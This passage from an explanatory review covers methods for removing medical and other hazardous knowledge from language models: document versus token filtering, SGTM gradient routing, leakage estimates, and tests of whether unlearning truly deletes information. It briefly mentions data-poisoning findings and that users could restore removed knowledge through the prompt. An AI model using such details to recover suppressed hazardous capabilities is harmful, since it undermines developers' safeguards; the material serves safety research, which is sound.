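| Not flagged, more than a tenth medical | 190 | 38,000 | 152,000 |
| Not flagged, a tenth medical or less | 400 | 12,000 | 388,000 |
| No medical tokens | 230 | 0 | 230,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 140,000 | 860,000 |

Removing the flagged documents deletes 90,000 medical tokens and 90,000 harmless ones, and leaves 50,000 medical tokens in the corpus. If the developer lowers the threshold until the filter also removes the next 190 documents, only 12,000 medical tokens remain, but the number of harmless tokens deleted rises to 242,000. Removing every document that contains any medicine would delete 77% of the corpus. A token filter with perfect labels would delete all 140,000 medical tokens and nothing else.

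Real token labels are imperfect, and F1 can make them look better than they would be on ordinary text. Rathi and Radford report an accuracy of 0.89 for their token classifier, almost the same as its F1, as one would expect if about half of the test tokens were medical. In the example corpus only 14% are. If the classifier is right about 89% of medical tokens and 89% of the others, it removes 124,600 medical tokens and 94,600 harmless ones, which gives a precision of about 57% and an F1 of about 0.69. Even so, it catches 89% of the medical tokens, while the document filter catches 64% and removes nearly as much harmless text. Token filtering also did better in Rathi and Radford's experiments with trained models.

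Tokens can be filtered by loss masking or by removal. Loss masking leaves medical words in the text but does not train the model to predict them. This keeps sentences intact, but the model may still learn something about the words from its input. Removal prevents this by also replacing each medical word with a placeholder, which leaves gaps in the text.

### What wrong labels do

Rathi and Radford tested the effect of bad labels by adding errors on purpose. They took the output of their best classifier, flipped each label with probability r, and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the filtered text. A label ends up correct if the classifier was right and the label stayed as it was, or if the classifier was wrong and the flip corrected it. With a classifier accuracy of a, the error rate is therefore

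error = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a).

With a = 0.89, the error rate is 11% before any flips, 14.9% when r is 5%, and 18.8% when r is 10%.

They measured the damage by compute slowdown, which is how many times more compute a filtered model needs than an unfiltered one to reach the same medical loss. Small increases in label error made filtering much less effective when the labels were fairly good, but mattered less when the labels were already poor.

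The example corpus suggests why. An 89% accurate classifier misses 15,400 of the 140,000 medical tokens. Flipping 5% of its labels raises that to 20,860, about a third more. Raising the share of flipped labels from 40% to 45% increases the number of missed tokens by only about 9%.

Random flips let through a few words from every part of medicine, but a real classifier's mistakes tend to cluster. A filter that does not recognise dentistry, for example, lets through most of dentistry, and a model might learn that field almost as well as it would from unfiltered data. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about gaps of this kind. Loss on held-out text might not reveal them either, because Rathi and Radford used the same autoencoder procedure to strip unrelated tokens from their medical and biological test texts.

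#### Filtering more than necessary

A developer who cannot improve a classifier can lower its threshold so that it marks more tokens as medical, which increases recall but reduces precision. Rathi and Radford argue that this works because an aggressive filter removes nearly all the medical text but leaves some text on other subjects, from which a large enough model can still learn them. In their experiments, as models grew, removing more tokens gave a better balance between high medical loss and low loss elsewhere. At any given size, it also made performance worse on all subjects.

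They conclude from this that even a bad classifier can make a good filter if the developer has enough compute. Their evidence is indirect, because they varied the threshold of their best classifier and did not test a poor one. A poor classifier might score some medical passages so low that a threshold low enough to catch them would also remove most of the corpus. The largest model had 521 million parameters, so the benefit of unlimited compute is also an extrapolation.

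A separate experiment compared the classifiers in the table above as filters. Every threshold was set so that exactly 20% of tokens counted as medical, so the filters differed only in which tokens they selected. The more accurate classifiers produced better filters. A lower threshold can partly make up for a weak classifier, but improving the classifier still helps.

#### Labels for sentences and documents

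The autoencoder method may not work for more specialised domains, because a small model might lack features for them. Rathi and Radford therefore tried coarser labels. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled whole sentences or documents, and each token took the label of its sentence or document. In a document labelled medical, this marks "the" and "Tuesday" as medical along with "catheter".

Token classifiers trained on these labels were only slightly worse, and so were the models trained on the text they filtered, although the gap widened as the models grew. The difference was probably small because the errors partly cancel out. The probe is unlikely to associate "Tuesday" with medicine, because the word appears in both medical and non-medical documents, whereas "catheter" appears almost only in medical ones.

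They also tested whether a strong classifier could learn from a weak one. They trained probes on a pair of models with 13 million parameters each, used them to label new text, and trained a probe on the largest pair with those labels. The stronger classifier did better than the weak one on tokens but consistently worse on documents. This matters for large models because the labels in this study came from systems far more capable than the models under test, and a developer training the most capable model available has no stronger system to provide labels.

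Even with perfect labels, the classifier would look for text that contains medical knowledge, while the aim is to remove text that makes the model better at medicine. Some passages may improve medical ability without mentioning medicine, and this kind of filter cannot find them.

### Ranking documents instead

Glarou and Jaggi used almost the same definition for DETER but applied it to whole documents. They instructed Qwen3, an open language model, to judge documents by subject rather than vocabulary, and it labelled 50,000 web documents by majority vote over five attempts. They then trained a simple classifier on these labels to rank the corpus.

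At its best threshold, this classifier reached an F1 of 0.78 on the test documents, but it would have left 15% of the medical documents in the training data. Glarou and Jaggi judged this too many, because a model's medical loss falls quickly when even a few medical documents get past the filter. They cut deeper, removing 20% of all tokens. This caught 99% of the medical documents, but with a precision of only 0.45, so more than half of what they removed was not medical by their own labels. The deeper cut lowered the F1 to about 0.62, but F1 weights precision and recall equally, and for removal, missing a medical document may matter more than losing a harmless one.

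For gradient ascent, they used the same ranking but put precision ahead of recall. Including a harmless document would do more damage here than in filtering, because gradient ascent trains the model to predict the document badly, while filtering only deletes it. They therefore took only the top 5% of tokens, where precision was 0.94 and recall 0.51.

Their figures also show how much the size of a domain depends on the labeller. If the documents they removed were of average length, a precision of 0.45 implies that about 9% of the corpus was medical. Rathi and Radford's document classifier flagged 18% of documents from the same collection of web text, under nearly the same definition. False alarms may explain part of the difference. The instructions also differed, with Qwen3 choosing among five classes and Claude Sonnet 4 answering yes or no.

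Glarou and Jaggi set up a buffer zone between medicine and biology. They sorted bioRxiv papers by the subjects that authors had assigned and set aside eight subjects as close to medicine, including immunology, microbiology, neuroscience and epidemiology. Epidemiology is in the buffer zone even though they define medicine to exclude it. They used the other 18 subjects to measure damage to biology. Leaving out these eight subjects makes the biology score cleaner, but it also excludes the subjects where damage is most likely. They measured the eight separately and found that suppression harmed them more than the rest of biology at every model size.

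## What removing medicine did to the models

Rathi and Radford used their classifiers to make three filtered versions of an educational web text dataset. They trained models of six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, on each version and on the unfiltered original. They could then measure how much each filter affected medical ability and whether the effect changed with model size.

### Three ways to filter a sentence

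Suppose the corpus contains a newspaper article about a hospital car park that includes the sentence "The nurse changed the catheter before lunch." A document filter would probably keep the article because it is mostly about parking, and the model would learn to predict every word, including "catheter".

With loss masking, if R is the set of tokens that the classifier labels as non-medical, training minimises

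L = −(1/|R|) Σ log p(token | the tokens before it),

where the sum runs only over the tokens in R. Nothing in this sum rewards the model for predicting "catheter", but the word is still part of the input when the model predicts "before" and "lunch".

Removal replaces every medical word with the same placeholder, so the model learns, for example, from a sentence in which a nurse changed something unnamed. The model also can't use the missing word to learn about the harmless words nearby, which is one reason to expect removal to do more damage to its abilities outside medicine.

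Both token methods use the same labels, so any difference in their results shows how much a model can learn about medicine merely from having medical words in its input.

### Loss on medical text

On PubMed articles, token filtering consistently led to a higher loss than document filtering. For the same increase in medical loss, it also did less damage to biology and the more distant retained domains.

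The filtered models still got better at predicting medical text as they grew, but improved more slowly than the unfiltered ones, so the gap widened with size. Some of this improvement probably came from medical words that the classifier had missed. Some may also have come from larger models being better at predicting the grammar and ordinary vocabulary of medical articles.

Token filtering itself causes part of this loss, because a model trained with loss masking will predict "catheter" badly even if it has learned from context what a catheter does. A high loss may also be easy to reverse. RMU, the post-hoc method, produced a model with about three times the medical loss of one trained with token removal, but much of that increase disappeared within a few steps of further training.

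### How large the effect is in compute

It is hard to judge from a loss figure alone whether a model has become slightly or drastically worse. Rathi and Radford therefore converted the losses into amounts of computation. They plotted the medical loss of the unfiltered models against the compute used to train them and found the point on this curve where the loss equalled that of a given filtered model. The compute slowdown is

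S = C(filtered) / C(unfiltered),

where C(filtered) is the compute used to train the filtered model and C(unfiltered) is the compute at the matching point on the curve. For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, S was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal.

Researchers use the same kind of ratio to measure improvements in training. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) applies it to a change in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. The better division had the same effect as multiplying compute by 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2, and by 4 for models the size of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Even the 30-fold slowdown from document filtering is large by comparison.

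#### The size of the matching model

The slowdown is easier to picture as a model size. Training compute is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. This is a standard approximation, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses in explaining how loss depends on scale. A common rule sets D at about 20 tokens per parameter. Glarou and Jaggi followed it, and Rathi and Radford seem to have used it as their reference point, since they describe a 61-million-parameter classifier model trained on 4.8 billion tokens as having had four times the standard amount.

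With D = 20N, compute is 120N², so the number of parameters grows as the square root of compute. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, give the same relationship for the Chinchilla scaling law, the research result behind the rule. The size of the matching unfiltered model is therefore

N(unfiltered) = N(filtered) / √S.

The largest models had 1.816 billion parameters, which gives the following estimates.

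| Model | Slowdown | Training compute (operations) | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter model | – | 4.0 × 10²⁰ | 1,816 million | 36 billion |
| Unfiltered match for document filtering | 30 | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 332 million | 6.6 billion |
| Unfiltered match for token removal | 7,000 | 5.7 × 10¹⁶ | 22 million | 0.4 billion |

After token removal, the largest model therefore predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 1/84 as many parameters. The constants 6 and 20 cancel in the ratio, so the result requires only that every model was trained on the same number of tokens per parameter.

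#### A point beyond the end of the curve

The estimate of 22 million parameters reveals a difficulty. The smallest model in the stated series has 61 million parameters, and under the same assumptions the largest slowdown that such a series can show directly is

(1,816 / 61)² ≈ 890.

The figure of 7,000 therefore seems to require extending the unfiltered curve down to about an eighth of the compute of its smallest model. Rathi and Radford's appendix describes the method as linear interpolation on logarithmic axes, which means reading between measured points, and does not mention extending the line. Their list of model settings also includes a 13-million-parameter model, but the only use they describe for it is building a deliberately weak classifier. If they also trained an unfiltered language model of that size for the curve, 7,000 would fall within its range, but the appendix does not make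 clear whether they did.

If they did extend the line, the figure is probably somewhat too high. No model can predict text perfectly, so losses level off as compute grows, and on logarithmic axes the curve is steeper for small models than for large ones. A straight line extended towards smaller models would therefore underestimate their medical loss. But the filtered model would still have a higher medical loss than the 61-million-parameter baseline, so the slowdown would be at least about 890, or about 30 times the slowdown from document filtering. The ranking of the two methods would not change.

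#### Why the number grows with scale

The slowdown is not a fixed property of a filter. If the unfiltered models follow L = A × C^(−α) and the filtered ones follow L = B × C^(−β), setting the two losses equal gives

S = (B/A)^(1/α) × C(filtered)^(1 − β/α).

Rathi and Radford found that β was smaller than α on medical text, which makes the last exponent positive, so S rises with compute. If β were half of α, for example, training with 100 times as much compute would multiply the slowdown by ten. They warn that the trend might reverse, because a large enough model might learn a lot from the few medical passages left after filtering.

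The formula also helps explain how the slowdown can be in the thousands. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a moderate difference in loss corresponds to a very large difference in compute. With an illustrative α of 0.05, a slowdown of 7,000 means that medical loss is about 56% higher than that of an unfiltered model of the same size, and a slowdown of 30 means that it is about 19% higher. The slowdown doesn't measure how hard it would be to restore the missing knowledge, because it compares models trained from scratch.

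### Medical exams

Multiple-choice exams address one weakness of loss as a measure. Rathi and Radford had trained their largest models to answer with the letter of the correct option, so a model could pass without producing any medical words. A model that had merely learned from loss masking to avoid producing the word "catheter" might still have chosen the right answer.

The filtered models scored near chance on MedMCQA and MedQA-USMLE. Token filtering lowered scores more than document filtering did on MedQA-USMLE and on the medical subjects in MMLU. Loss masking kept medical words in the model's input throughout pretraining but did not train the model to predict them, and it did not learn enough to pass.

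Rathi and Radford also tested the models before any exam training. They computed the loss on the text of each possible answer and took the answer with the lowest loss as the model's choice. The scores followed the same general pattern, so the exam training is unlikely to have caused the difference between filtered and unfiltered models.

An exam cannot rank two models that both score near chance, even if one retains much more medicine than the other. A model might know that two drugs belong to the same family and still be unable to choose between four treatments. Glarou and Jaggi recorded the loss on the correct answer, which can detect such partial knowledge. By that measure, token removal raised medical loss about twice as much as document filtering at every model size they trained.

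### Answers to health questions

People ask chat models questions in their own words, so Rathi and Radford also trained the largest models as chat assistants and gave them questions from HealthSearchQA. They used 460,000 example conversations for the training, after a larger set of 1.1 million had made the models less coherent.

Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer was factually correct, tried to be relevant, and was in fluent English. Token filtering reduced the share of correct answers by a factor of 10 according to the main text and by up to 20 according to a figure caption. If 60% of the unfiltered model's answers had been correct, these factors would mean 6% and 3%, so the discrepancy matters little for the conclusion. The shares of relevant and fluent answers fell by up to a factor of three. Document filtering also made the answers worse, but by less.

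Rathi and Radford print sample answers that partly explain these figures. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all three filtered models started discussing temperature. They had kept the everyday meaning of "cold" but lost the medical one. The model trained with loss masking named bullying and social media as causes of botulism, and the one trained with removal recommended regular "lung cleaning" against lung cancer.

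The document-filtered model's answers made less sense than the unfiltered model's but still showed some medical knowledge. It repeated "lung cancer" three times in a list of types of lung cancer, then correctly named chemotherapy, radiation therapy and surgery as treatments. For a blood clot in an artery, it suggested blood thinners. One would expect this if a document filter leaves a good deal of medicine in articles about other subjects. The printed answers cover only five randomly chosen questions, so they illustrate the scores but add little evidence.

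The correctness score may also overstate how much useful medical knowledge a filtered model has left, because Claude Sonnet 4 was instructed to judge each answer in isolation and could mark an answer correct even if it didn't address the question. A true remark about the benefits of exercise would pass as a reply to a question about eye disease. The coherence score shows a separate effect, since a model that starts repeating itself is useless on a subject regardless of what it knows.

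To check for wider damage, Rathi and Radford had Claude Sonnet 4 judge answers to 3,000 questions from Alpaca, a general set of instructions. The filtered models did very slightly worse than the unfiltered one. Rathi and Radford trained each model only once, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

### The cost to biology

On Rathi and Radford's exams, token filtering slightly lowered biology scores but had no visible effect on other subjects, scientific or not. The damage was concentrated near the boundary of the forget domain, where the classifier is most likely to mistake retained text for medicine.

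Glarou and Jaggi repeated the comparison of document filtering and token removal in their own models. Their document filter removed 20% of all tokens at every model size, and their token filter removed 15%, except in the largest model, where it also removed 20%. They also tested DETER, their combination of document filtering and gradient ascent. The table gives the increase in loss on the correct exam answers before any further medical training, relative to an unfiltered model of the same size.

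| Parameters | Document filter: medicine | Document filter: biology | Token removal: medicine | Token removal: biology | DETER: medicine | DETER: biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.39 | 0.49 | 2.39 | 0.80 | 3.94 | 1.01 |
| 224 million | 1.24 | 0.30 | 2.47 | 0.61 | 4.19 | 0.73 |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 0.40 | 2.61 | 0.72 | 4.79 | 0.70 |
| 1,030 million | 1.27 | 0.44 | 3.04 | 1.01 | 4.09 | 0.59 |

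Token removal harmed the models' performance in both medicine and biology about twice as much as document filtering did. The increase in biology loss was 24% to 35% of the increase in medical loss for document filtering, and 25% to 33% for token removal. By this measure, token removal was not noticeably more selective.

These figures do not refute Rathi and Radford's finding that token filtering offers the better trade-off. Rathi and Radford compared the methods across a range of filter strengths, whereas the table has one document filter and one token filter at each size. A document filter strong enough to harm medicine as much as token removal did might have harmed biology far more. But the table suggests that the harm to biology can be more than slight when researchers measure it by loss instead of exam scores.

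DETER became more selective as models grew. The loss in biology fell from 26% of the effect on medicine in the smallest model to 14% in the largest. Glarou and Jaggi used weaker gradient ascent in the largest model, so the change between the two largest models can't be attributed to size alone. They also pretrained each model only once, so small differences between neighbouring rows are unreliable.

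Removing medicine did much less harm to performance on subjects further from it. On the general MMLU questions, the losses of all these models stayed within 0.17 of the unfiltered baseline. On ordinary retained web text, the document-filtered models did slightly better than the baseline, with a loss 0.02 to 0.03 lower. They had trained for the same number of steps, so more text like that in the test replaced the deleted medical documents. Token removal raised this loss by 0.02 to 0.06. Part of that increase may come from medical words in the test documents, since documents on other subjects can pass the document filter and still contain a few.

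The choice of test text can change how selective a filter appears. In Glarou and Jaggi's 113-million-parameter models, document filtering raised the loss on biology preprints 1.29 times as much as the loss on PubMed text, but the same model's performance on exam questions fell about three times as much in medicine as in biology. This may be because they tested biology on abstracts, which are dense with technical terms, while a full medical paper also contains plenty of ordinary prose that a filtered model can predict well. Rathi and Radford reduced this problem by stripping unrelated words from their medical and biological test texts.

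### Filtering late in training

Because pretraining corpora are so large, a developer might prefer to filter only the data the model sees last. Rathi and Radford tested this with loss masking in models of up to 521 million parameters, varying when in training the filter started. Starting it 40% of the way through made it less effective, reducing the compute slowdown to about a tenth of that from filtering throughout, and longer delays weakened it further.

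A rough calculation shows why delaying the filter weakens it so much. A model that trains without a filter for the first 40% of its run has already learned from 40% of the medical text. If it forgot none of this, it would be at least about as good at medicine as an unfiltered model stopped at that point, so the slowdown would be about 1/0.4, or 2.5. Any slowdown beyond that has to come from forgetting during the rest of training, which is a much weaker effect than never having learned the material.

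A developer therefore has to decide what to filter before the main training run begins. If someone recognises a hazard halfway through, the model has already learned part of it. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could use the finding to offer a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to vetted users. The developer could make the second by adding the dual-use text back late in training, which they think would be fairly cheap for the developer but still expensive for an attacker.

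### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

A filtered model may not be able to learn to refuse medical questions, because it has to recognise a subject about which it has learned very little. Rathi and Radford cite earlier studies in which models that had seen less toxic text in pretraining were worse at recognising it, and models that had seen more were easier to steer away from producing it. By analogy, a developer might do better to teach a model medicine and then teach it when to refuse medical questions.

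Rathi and Radford tested whether their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models could learn to refuse health questions and still answer others. They trained each model to respond to HealthSearchQA questions with a one-sentence refusal and to answer Alpaca questions normally, and repeated this training with three random seeds. They then gave the models new questions from both sets, and Claude Sonnet 4 sorted the replies into refusals and answers.

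| Pretraining data | Refusals of health questions | Refusals of general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Token removal | Twice the unfiltered model's rate | No notable increase |
| Loss masking | Slightly below the unfiltered model's rate | No notable increase |
| Document filtering | Only slightly above its own rate for general questions | Almost as frequent as for health questions |

The model trained with removal therefore learned the rule better than the unfiltered model, even though the unfiltered model had learned far more medicine. The document-filtered model learned to refuse, but it also refused general questions, which would make it irritating to use. When Rathi and Radford trained the models to output a special refusal marker instead of a sentence, removal again worked best. The document-filtered model seldom refused general questions in that version, so its earlier poor result depends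 partly on the form of the refusal.

The researchers also tested whether the models' internal representations distinguished medical from non-medical tokens. They fitted a linear probe to each model's representations, using the same kind of simple classifier they had used for filtering. Probes on the filtered models performed only slightly worse than the probe on the unfiltered model, and the difference shrank as the models grew. A model can therefore represent whether a word is medical while having learned little about what it means.

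#### Familiar and unfamiliar words

Rathi and Radford's explanation is that a filtered model can refuse medical questions just by separating words it has trained on from words it has not, without understanding medicine. To that model, "catheter" is unfamiliar while "bicycle" is familiar, and refusal training can use that difference. An unfiltered model has learned both words well, so it must find a boundary between two familiar subjects.

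This shortcut doesn't work for toxic text, because insults and threats consist largely of words that also appear in harmless sentences. A model that has never seen toxic text has still seen most of the words in it, but not how people combine them to hurt someone. On this account, the toxicity studies and the medical experiment are compatible because they tested different kinds of recognition.

The account also fits the differences between the filters, although Rathi and Radford did not test this directly. Loss masking leaves medical words in the input, so the model becomes partly familiar with them. Document filtering leaves many of them in articles on other subjects, where the model learns to predict them like any other word. The contrast between familiar and unfamiliar words should therefore be weaker with either filter than with removal, and both filters led to less accurate refusals.

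If a filtered model recognises medicine mainly by its unfamiliarity, it should have trouble telling two unfamiliar branches of medicine apart. Rathi and Radford tested this by fitting probes to distinguish neurology from infectious disease in text from medRxiv, a repository of medical preprints. Models trained with token filtering did substantially worse than both the unfiltered and the document-filtered models, although all the models were about equally good at separating either subfield from non-medical text.

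This limits how precisely a developer could control a filtered model. A developer might want the model to refuse questions about infectious disease but refer people with neurological symptoms to a doctor, which would be hard to teach a model that can't distinguish the two subjects. However, the subfield test used only 61-million-parameter models. The gap in recognising medicine as a whole narrowed in larger models, and the gap in distinguishing subfields might too.

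## Languages, encyclopedia topics and invented facts as proxies

We don't know exactly how much medical text Rathi and Radford's filter left in their corpus, because the only labels for checking it came from an automatic procedure that also made mistakes. Experimenters can avoid this problem by building the training data themselves. If the data consists of English stories and their Spanish translations, every token has a known label, and experimenters can hide a chosen share of the labels and measure the effect. With invented facts, they can also ensure that no fact helps predict another. These proxies resemble knowledge about weapons even less than medicine does, but they can show how well a method works when some labels are wrong and whether it deletes knowledge or only hides it.

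### Gradient routing and the woodland stories

SGTM is a variant of gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced in *Gradient Routing* (2024). Training adjusts each of a network's parameters using its gradient, a number that gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error on the current text. Gradient routing zeroes or reweights some gradients according to the text's label, so the experimenter controls which part of the network learns from which text.

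Cloud and colleagues tested capability removal on a model with 28 million parameters and simple children's stories. The forget domain was every story that contained "forest", "tree", "woodland" or one of their plurals, which made up a fifth of the data. A program can apply this rule without error. To imitate an imperfect classifier, the researchers then hid the labels of some woodland stories and treated those stories as retain text. They added extra neurons to the network and steered what it learned from the labelled woodland stories into those neurons. After training, they deleted the extra neurons and repaired the damage with a little more training on other stories.

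Whenever some labels were missing, gradient routing raised the loss on woodland stories more than data filtering did, even after the researchers retrained the models on 64 woodland stories. When every label was present, filtering was the most resistant to retraining. Gradient routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

Cloud and colleagues call the effect behind this result absorption. The labelled stories create woodland features in the spare neurons. These neurons are also active when the model processes an unlabelled woodland story, so they already help to predict it. This leaves less error to correct, so the rest of the network is less likely to learn the same features. Tests of a rival design, DEMix, support this account. DEMix gives each domain its own module and uses only one module at a time, so the forget module does not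 help to predict unlabelled stories. It failed to remove the woodland stories unless all of them had labels.

In another experiment, the researchers routed only the word "California" to a single number in the internal representations of a 303-million-parameter model. Afterwards, the words most closely associated with that number included "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. Routing a single word can therefore also concentrate related knowledge in the same place.

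The method seriously damaged a larger model's performance on ordinary text. When the researchers routed 20 words related to virology in a model with 700 million parameters, deletion raised the loss by 1.94 on ordinary web text and by 1.69 on the biology papers that accompany WMDP. After some repair, and retraining on two of the papers, the increases were 0.03 on web text and 0.18 on the biology papers. The removal was then selective, but much smaller than it had appeared immediately after deletion.

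### How SGTM treats each kind of text

Cloud and colleagues blocked gradients at the activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. Training computes gradients from the last layer back to the first, so blocking them partway also changes the updates to earlier parameters. Shilov and colleagues instead computed all the gradients and then discarded those that would have changed the wrong parameters, which left the remaining gradients the same as in ordinary training.

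The parameters that the developer reserves and later deletes belong to some attention heads, which move information between tokens, and some hidden units, which process each token separately. Text with a forget label updates only the reserved parameters. Text with a retain label updates only the others, with the reserved ones switched off. Unlabelled text updates all the parameters, as in ordinary training, and this makes absorption possible. Only part of the harmless text needs a retain label. In the bilingual experiment, a quarter of the English stories had one and the rest were unlabelled.

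### Removing Spanish from bilingual stories

The stories came from TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by a language model, and another model, Claude 3 Haiku, translated them into Spanish. The English text had 466 million tokens and the Spanish text 718 million, because the tokenizer was built mainly for English and splits Spanish words into more pieces. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters for one pass over the whole collection. They varied the share of Spanish stories without a forget label and compared SGTM with a filter that deleted only the labelled Spanish stories.

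Before comparing losses, they corrected for the general suppression of Spanish words that deletion can cause, which makes a model seem to have lost more Spanish than it has. The vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so a model that gave each of them the same probability would have a loss of

log 50,257 ≈ 10.8,

and a suppressed model can do even worse. For the correction, the researchers gave each token in the vocabulary one adjustable number, or bias, which they added to the token's score before converting the scores to probabilities. They trained these biases to minimise

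L(forget) + 100 × L(retain),

while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The large weight on retain text prevented the correction from improving Spanish at the expense of English.

A token's bias is the same in every sentence. It can make "jardín" more likely in general, but not specifically where a story is about to mention a garden. The correction therefore undoes crude suppression without teaching the model much Spanish. Loss that stays high after the correction is better evidence of missing knowledge than high loss before it. Shilov and colleagues applied the same correction to the filtered models, so the comparison was fair.

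With filtering, the corrected Spanish loss fell quickly once a few Spanish stories got past the filter. With SGTM, the loss fell much more slowly and was higher than with filtering at every error rate above zero. SGTM also did better than the original form of gradient routing on both languages. When 1% of the Spanish stories had no label, SGTM's final Spanish loss was almost as high as with a perfect filter.

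SGTM made the model worse at English than filtering did. At the end of training, the SGTM model predicted English about as well as the filtered model had after 80% of its training. In a further test, the researchers also mislabeled some English stories as text to forget. SGTM's advantage in removing Spanish was greatest when the simulated classifier found between 40% and 80% of the Spanish stories, and it disappeared when the classifier found all of them. A developer with a nearly perfect classifier would therefore gain little from SGTM and would still end up with a model that is worse at English.

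### Leakage

With known labels, Shilov and colleagues could also estimate how much Spanish the model learned outside the reserved part. They trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus different amounts of Spanish, and recorded the Spanish loss of each. This gave a curve on which they could look up the amount of Spanish that corresponded to the loss of any SGTM model. They define leakage as

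leakage = (Spanish tokens that give an ordinary model the same Spanish loss) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens in the SGTM run).

A leakage of 1 means that the model kept as much from the unlabelled text as it would have learned in ordinary training. Data filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because the model trains normally on whatever the filter misses. A leakage of 0 means that the model kept nothing from the unlabelled text after deletion.

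In the paper's example, 20% of the Spanish tokens, about 144 million, had no label. After deletion, the SGTM model had the same Spanish loss as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, so

leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007.

A filter would have to catch about 99.87% of the 718 million Spanish tokens in the data to leave only 965,000. By this measure, SGTM with a classifier that missed a fifth of the Spanish did as well as filtering would with a classifier that missed about one token in 740.

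This comparison probably understates SGTM's leakage. The researchers calculated leakage from uncorrected losses to keep the comparison between model sizes simple. If deletion also lowered the probabilities of Spanish words in general, the SGTM model's loss would have been higher than its knowledge of Spanish warranted. It would then have matched an ordinary model trained on less Spanish, which would have made the leakage estimate too low. The published figures do not show how large this effect was.

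Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. In the largest model, it stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish had no label. Shilov and colleagues find this encouraging because data filtering may become less effective as models grow. They cite research on data poisoning (deliberately planting harmful training text), which found that the number of planted documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. A larger training set would then require a more accurate filter. But the larger bilingual models also trained on more text, so the experiment does not separate the effect of model size from the effect of more labelled Spanish.

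The researchers looked for absorption directly by measuring how strongly Spanish and English stories would change each part of a trained model without routing. Spanish stories mainly changed the reserved parameters, and English stories mainly changed the others. This fits the explanation, but they had trained this model with perfect labels, so the measurement shows what happens once the languages are already separate and is weaker evidence of how they separate when many labels are missing. The parameters outside the reserved part also received updates of similar size from both languages, and the researchers suspect that the direction of the updates matters too.

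### Removing biology from Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues also tested SGTM on biology, which has a less distinct vocabulary than Spanish. They removed it from their 254-million-parameter Wikipedia model, reserving one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each layer.

Wikipedia's classifier scores articles against 64 topics, and the researchers gave each article only its highest-scoring topic. Biology articles contained 3.7% of all tokens. The researchers added no artificial labeling errors, because the labels were already imperfect. For example, an article about a hereditary disease may be labeled medicine but still explain a good deal of genetics. These imperfect labels make the experiment more realistic than the bilingual one, but nobody knows how much biology remained outside the biology articles.

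They compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed only the biology articles. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, where more biology was likely to remain. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so other articles replaced the ones the filters removed.

The researchers interpreted the losses by converting them into a compute penalty, the percentage of training compute that an unfiltered model could do without and still reach the same loss. A negative penalty means the model did better than the unfiltered baseline.

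| Test articles | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General subjects | −10% | −15% | 5% |

The paper gives the penalty on general subjects as 5% in some places and 6% in others. For biology, the penalties correspond to compute slowdowns of about 20, 25 and 100. The last figure is uncertain because it lies beyond the range the researchers measured. They fitted their curve to unfiltered models of 34 million to 254 million parameters, and the smallest used about 1/56 of the compute of the largest. Even a small rounding of the 99% would also change the figure a lot.

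Whether SGTM did better than the weak filter depends on how one compares them. Shilov and colleagues recorded the losses on biology and retained text throughout training. When they compared models at the same loss on retained text, SGTM always had the higher biology loss. Its advantage is less clear if one compares the finished models. Using SGTM instead of the weak filter makes biology about five times as hard to learn, but it raises the penalty on the neighbouring subjects from 7% to 38% and also harms the general subjects. This might be a good trade for a very dangerous forget domain. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty of 95% might suggest that ordinary filtering is good enough for this task, though they add that larger models may learn more from the few examples that escape a filter.

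A few very bad predictions can raise an average loss, so the researchers also looked at the corrected losses of individual tokens and found that SGTM had raised them across much of the biology text. The results followed the same pattern when they removed articles on the military and warfare instead of biology, which suggests that the finding is not peculiar to biology.

SGTM could in principle produce two models from one training run, a full version for vetted users and a version without the reserved part for everyone else. The settings that removed biology best were unsuitable for this because the model already had a biology penalty of 85% before the deletion. The labelled biology articles could change only a small part of the network, so the model never learned the subject well. With looser settings, the penalty was 30% before deletion and 88% after it, but the version for everyone else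 then had biology removed less thoroughly than a model trained with the weak filter.

All these results come from measuring loss. Shilov and colleagues point out that biology probably makes up a larger share of Wikipedia than a real hazardous topic would of a training corpus. They also expect that a user could get around SGTM by putting the missing information into the prompt.

### Facts that give no clue to one another

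A model may still have the knowledge even if its loss is high after unlearning. Researchers can train it further on the forget domain and measure how quickly it recovers, but the result is hard to interpret. If the model answers medical questions correctly after training on medical text, it may have recovered old knowledge or learned the answers from the new text.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, separated these possibilities by using facts that are independent of one another. They applied an unlearning method to all the facts, retrained the model on four fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. For example, the year *Pac-Man* came out, 1980, doesn't help anyone work out when Juan Carlos became king of Spain. If a model retrained on the first date can give the second, the unlearning must have left that information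 in the model.

They define complete removal with mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If Y is the correct answer to a question, θ the original parameters and U the unlearning method, the information has gone only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

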